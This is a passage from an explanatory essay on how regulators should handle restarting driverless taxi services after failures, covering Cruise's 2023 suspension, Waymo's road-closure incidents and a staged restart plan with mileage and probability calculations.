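The April rules also create a very short pause that ends by itself. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars during an emergency such as a fire. Cars already inside have two minutes to start leaving, and they may return when the emergency is over. Restarting by default is sensible here because the cars' software isn't the hazard.

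### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

General Motors' driverless taxi company, Cruise, shows what can happen when a regulator doubts the evidence it receives. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet. The DMV had no power to order the cut, and its alternative was to suspend Cruise.

On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The State Assembly paper records claims that Cruise misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV the whole video. The following year, it admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA.

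California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing on 24 October 2023. It set no end date and told Cruise what steps to take to apply for reinstatement. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but it soon stopped running its driverless cars nationwide. In 2024 it came back in stages. In Phoenix, people first drove the cars by hand, and then software drove with a person ready to take over. Cruise later did the same in Dallas and Houston and returned to the Bay Area with a few cars. It never regained its California permit to run cars without a human driver. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

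When a company conceals information, a restart becomes harder to justify because the regulator has to discount every later result. The heating company's chatbot needed two independent passes to justify a restart. If the regulator believed that the company reported half its failures as passes, the chatbot would need six. At some point it will be cheaper for the regulator to run the tests itself and charge the company for them.

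Concealment may not have been the only reason Cruise's business ended. Driverless taxis were expensive to develop, and General Motors had other uses for the money. The 2026 rules might not have saved Cruise either. They would have let the DMV require a person in every car instead of suspending the permits, but a regulator relies on the company's data to judge whether such a narrow restriction is working.

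When a company puts people back in its cars to catch the software's mistakes, it has to check those people too. After a car from another company, Pony.ai, hit a road divider in 2021, engineers traced the crash to a rounding error, and the company corrected it immediately. The DMV still required a safety driver when it reinstated the company's permit. It also suspended Pony.ai a second time, over its test drivers.

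### How large the first step should be

The first step should be small enough that the operator can stop it before much goes wrong. The danger with driverless cars is that they all run the same software and so make the same mistake. The three cars on Highway 101 all entered the same closure.

Suppose a taxi company has repaired a fault like Waymo's and wants no more than two cars to enter a closure before it can stop the rest. It has *N* cars on the freeway, a tenth of them pass each closure every hour, and it needs half an hour to notice a mistake and reroute the fleet. If the software misreads one closure every time, *N* × 0.1 × 0.5 cars will enter it. To keep that number to two, the company should have at most 40 cars in the first step. If it could detect the first entry and reroute the fleet within three minutes, it could start with 400.

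The cars cannot do all of this monitoring themselves, because a car that doesn't recognise roadworks won't report that it has driven into them. The company needs an independent source of information, such as the road agency's list of closures or a phone number for road crews, and it should run a drill before the restart to time its response.

The company also has to choose where to begin. Waymo started its public return in Phoenix, where the cars had missed ramp signs in April. Good results there would be only weak evidence about the Bay Area, where the cars had driven between cones in May. Starting in daytime would be safer but would teach the company little about roadworks at night. The safest first step often produces the least useful evidence, so it makes sense to test the dangerous conditions first, with a specialist at the wheel.

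### How many miles would reveal the fault

Suppose the company's old software wrongly entered roadworks once every 100,000 freeway miles. If the repair had done nothing, the cars would have to drive about 300,000 freeway miles to have a 95% chance of at least one wrongful entry, by the same calculation as for the chatbot's clean trials. Forty cars that each drive 200 freeway miles a day would take 38 days to cover that distance.

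The table gives the chance of seeing at least one wrong entry at three possible failure rates. The middle rate is what would remain if the repair removed 90% of the failures. The lowest is the rate the company considers acceptable.

| Freeway miles | One entry per 100,000 miles | One per million | One per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3 million | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |

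California requires at least 50,000 miles at each stage of testing before a new car or van can carry the public. That rule isn't meant for restarts and would work poorly for them, because an unrepaired fleet would probably pass. Driving 300,000 miles without a failure would show that the repair had some effect, but a fleet that still failed a tenth as often as before would have a 74% chance of passing that test. A stricter test of 3 million miles would take 40 cars more than a year, while 400 cars would need another 38 days. The company therefore has to expand the service before it can be sure of the repair, and must be able to shrink it again if it finds a failure.

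Most freeway miles contain no roadworks. If the cars pass a closure once every 1,000 miles, one entry into a closure per 100,000 miles means one failure per 100 closures. Specialists could seek out 300 closures and learn as much about this fault as they would from 300,000 ordinary miles. Ten cars that each passed ten closures a night would reach that number in three nights.

These need to be 300 different closures, because driving past the same row of cones 300 times would mostly show that the software can handle that row. The testers should also count a failure whenever the specialist has to take over to keep the car out. Otherwise, bad software could finish the test with no recorded failures because the specialist was attentive.

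### What should send it back a stage

The company could combine these numbers into a plan and agree on it with the regulator before the first car returns.

| Stage | Move on after | Go back if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Specialists drive past closures in every city | 300 different closures with no failure | A specialist has to keep a car out of a closure |
| 2. Forty driverless cars, no public riders | 300,000 miles with no entry | Any car enters a closure |
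| 3. Up to 400 cars, with public riders | 3 million miles with no entry | Any car enters a closure |
| 4. Full service | (final stage) | Two entries within 3 million miles, or one injury |

Stage 3 begins only if the company can reroute the cars within three minutes. A service with the acceptable failure rate would still have a 26% chance of being sent back to stage 2 during that stage. That is a fairly high rate of false alarms, but the service would keep running at stage 2 while engineers investigated, rather than shut down completely. A regulator that found this too strict could allow one entry if nobody was nearby, provided it decided this beforehand.

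A fixed trigger also saves time. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after its cars entered the closed lanes. In November, at least one of its cars was driving on a freeway the day after the Highway 101 failure, and the DMV imposed its restriction five days after that. Under the plan above, Waymo would have taken public riders off the freeway on 5 November without first deciding whether the incident was serious.

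The regulator needs a way to learn of a trigger without relying on the company. California now requires driverless car companies to report total miles as well as certain failures, so the DMV can calculate failure rates. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The company has to send that notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. If the officer sent a copy directly to the DMV, it would not have to wait for the company.

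### Proof after a failed restart

When a restart fails, the regulator learns about the company's test as well as the system. Suppose the regulator was 90% sure that the test caught 80% of faulty systems, and thought there was a 10% chance that it caught only 10% of them. The system passed two independent runs of the test, returned to service, and turned out to have been faulty all along. A test that catches 80% of faulty systems would miss the fault twice only 4% of the time, while one that catches 10% would do so 81% of the time. The regulator should now think there is a 69% chance that the test catches only 10% of faulty systems.

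Asking the company to pass the same test more times would therefore be an inefficient way to be stricter. The company needs new tests that the failed version doesn't pass. Waymo would need to recreate the Highway 101 closure and show that the November software drives into it and the new software does not. It would also need to try many closures unlike those in the earlier incidents, because it had already fixed one way its cars entered roadworks and then found another.

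The second restart might also need a different approver. A company that approved its own first restart should have to convince an outside party before the second. If the regulator approved the first, it could ask another agency or an independent laboratory to review the evidence. Each stage of the second return should last long enough that it would have revealed the fault in the first. If the first return failed after 2 million miles, a second that expands after 300,000 could easily repeat the mistake.

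The repair may have helped even though the cars failed again. If a repair removes nine failures in ten and the company then drives ten times as many miles, it will have as many incidents as before. Potter quotes Waymo calling the November episodes "largely isolated incidents". Judging that claim requires knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly between July and November, and Waymo should give the DMV that number. Even if the failure rate has fallen a lot, it may still be too high for the people working behind the cones, who didn't choose to share the road with the cars.
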